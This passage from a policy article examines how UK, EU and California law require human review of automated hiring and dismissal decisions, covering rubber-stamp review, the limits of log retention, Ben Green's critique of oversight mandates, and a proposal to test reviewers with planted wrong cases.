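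Even this test has the same weakness as SB 947. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the clock data before issuing a warning. If the clock is wrong, the manager is looking at the same wrong times.

Records can at least show when a reviewer isn't reading. If a log shows that a manager approved 300 rejections in 20 minutes, they spent an average of four seconds on each. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and a careful reviewer catches half of those errors, the chance of no reversals in 1,000 cases is less than 1%. A run that long without reversals therefore suggests that either the software is much more accurate than that or nobody is reading the cases. Frequent reversals don't prove that a review is good, as Hoffman and colleagues found with hiring managers.

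### While the system is running

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. It classes most AI used to filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance or decide on promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

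The Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. It requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The European Commission's own experiment, which included a warning about discrimination, suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, not for hiring or dismissal.

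The AI Act doesn't require anyone to read every rejection. An employer could probably meet its duties under the Act with a trained team that monitors the overall results and opens few individual files, but it would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR for each person.

The employer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is short for faults that nobody notices quickly. In the earlier example, where a system made 60 wrong decisions a month and each had a 0.1% chance of being discovered, the first discovery took nearly 17 months on average. An employer that kept logs for only six months would by then have deleted those from the first ten or eleven months, which would have been the easiest way to find the people harmed in that period.

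The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. At 60 wrong decisions a month, 1,440 people could be affected between evaluations. The evaluation is less frequent than New York's yearly audit but broader, because it covers working conditions and equal treatment in general. If it reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform has to change the system or stop using it.

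The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff with the authority to override the software, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining staff for doing so. HR staff at Amazon lacked that kind of authority.

### After a worker or applicant objects

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow an employer to let software make significant decisions alone if the employer provides safeguards. The employer must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask.

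Human review therefore has two functions in British law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's public-sector technology office. A meaningful review before a decision is made takes the decision outside these rules. Without one, a person must be available to review the decision afterwards. The ICO lets recruiters choose either approach, but expects those who choose the first to give every candidate a meaningful review.

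Reviewing rejections only on request takes far less time than reviewing all of them. Suppose software rejects 9,000 applicants and 1% of them ask for a review. At ten minutes each, those reviews take 15 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for reviewing every rejection. The employer can comply in full without anyone looking at the other 8,910.

If a decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health records, the employer needs explicit consent or a specific legal basis to leave the decision to software. An absence-management program that checks sick-leave records before proposing a dismissal may therefore fall under these stricter conditions, while one that ignores the records may not, even though it is much more likely to dismiss someone by mistake.

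The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, states that a reviewer should have the original facts that the system used and must consider any evidence sent by the person who asked for the review. The employer has one month to act, or up to three in complex cases. The ICO also advises employers to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026).

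The Platform Work Directive sets a faster timetable. A platform must give written reasons no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off. Of these rules, this last duty comes closest to requiring a company to learn from a complaint, though it doesn't expressly require a search for people already affected. Under such a rule, Shipt would have had to ask why its system didn't register that Sandra C. had finished her course.

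When software was the primary basis for a dismissal, SB 947 requires the employer to tell the employee so, name someone to contact, and describe the employee's own data on request. The employer doesn't have to reconsider the dismissal.

California's privacy rules partly fill this gap for larger businesses. From January 2027, a business that lets software make employment decisions without human involvement must notify people beforehand and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. When Newsom vetoed a broader version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, he argued that these rules would already cover part of the problem (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

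Under another exception in the privacy rules, a business that is hiring needn't offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer can check selection rates by group, but without outcomes for the people it rejected, it will struggle to show that the tool works.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers later delayed its start from February to the end of June 2026, amid pressure to narrow it. National Law Review's October analysis of SB 947 lists Colorado among the states that restrict automated employment decisions, but the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what employers there must do now.

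### Whether review duties can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on how people actually use algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting wrong outputs and correcting bias, yet the policies make a faulty system seem safe to use because somebody is supposedly watching it. When the system goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the output.

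The experiments on automation bias support the first step, at least for predictions about people. The second step is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems employers would have abandoned without a human reviewer to point to, but it is plausible. Uber cited its risk team to defend its deactivations, and the employers in the ICO's study relied on their managers' clicks.

Green's objection is much weaker for questions a reviewer can settle by checking a record, such as whether an absence was authorised. It is strongest where the reviewer has only the software's own data and a vague sense of whether a candidate is suitable.

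A law can require evidence that the review works. Green similarly proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm and show that its planned oversight is effective, and giving the public a say before the agency can adopt it. Private employers have no equivalent of that public approval, but a regulator could still require them to test their reviewers.

An employer could test a manager by adding 20 dismissals it knows to be wrong to the manager's queue over a year, making sure that none can take effect, and requiring the manager to stop at least 16. A manager who catches 90% of errors would pass about 96% of the time, one who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time, and one who approves everything would never pass. The test needs cases with known answers, so it suits decisions about absences, pay and missed deliveries far better than hiring.

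None of the main rules requires a company to test whether its reviewers would notice a mistake. The Amsterdam ruling and SB 947 come closer by putting the burden of proof on the company, but a company could meet that burden by showing that a qualified person looked at the file, without showing that the person would have noticed a mistake.

### The stage with the least protection

People have fewer rights to a review when software rejects them for a job than when it dismisses them from one. SB 947 does not cover hiring, although the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 did, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide whether to suspend or terminate a worker, but not whether to accept a new one. British employers may reject applicants automatically and review a rejection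 only if the applicant asks. Article 22 of the GDPR does require a person to review rejections before they are made, subject to the exception for large numbers of applications.

Even these duties may not cover simple rules. The ICO doesn't count recruiters' kill questions as decisions, and the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. An age limit like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used would still break discrimination law, but neither regime would require a person to review the applicants it rejected.

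One reason to treat dismissals more strictly than rejected applications is that losing a job usually harms a person more than being turned down for one. Another is that an employer has far fewer dismissals to review. But rejected applicants, who have no other review, benefit least from a right to review on request because they seldom have grounds to object.
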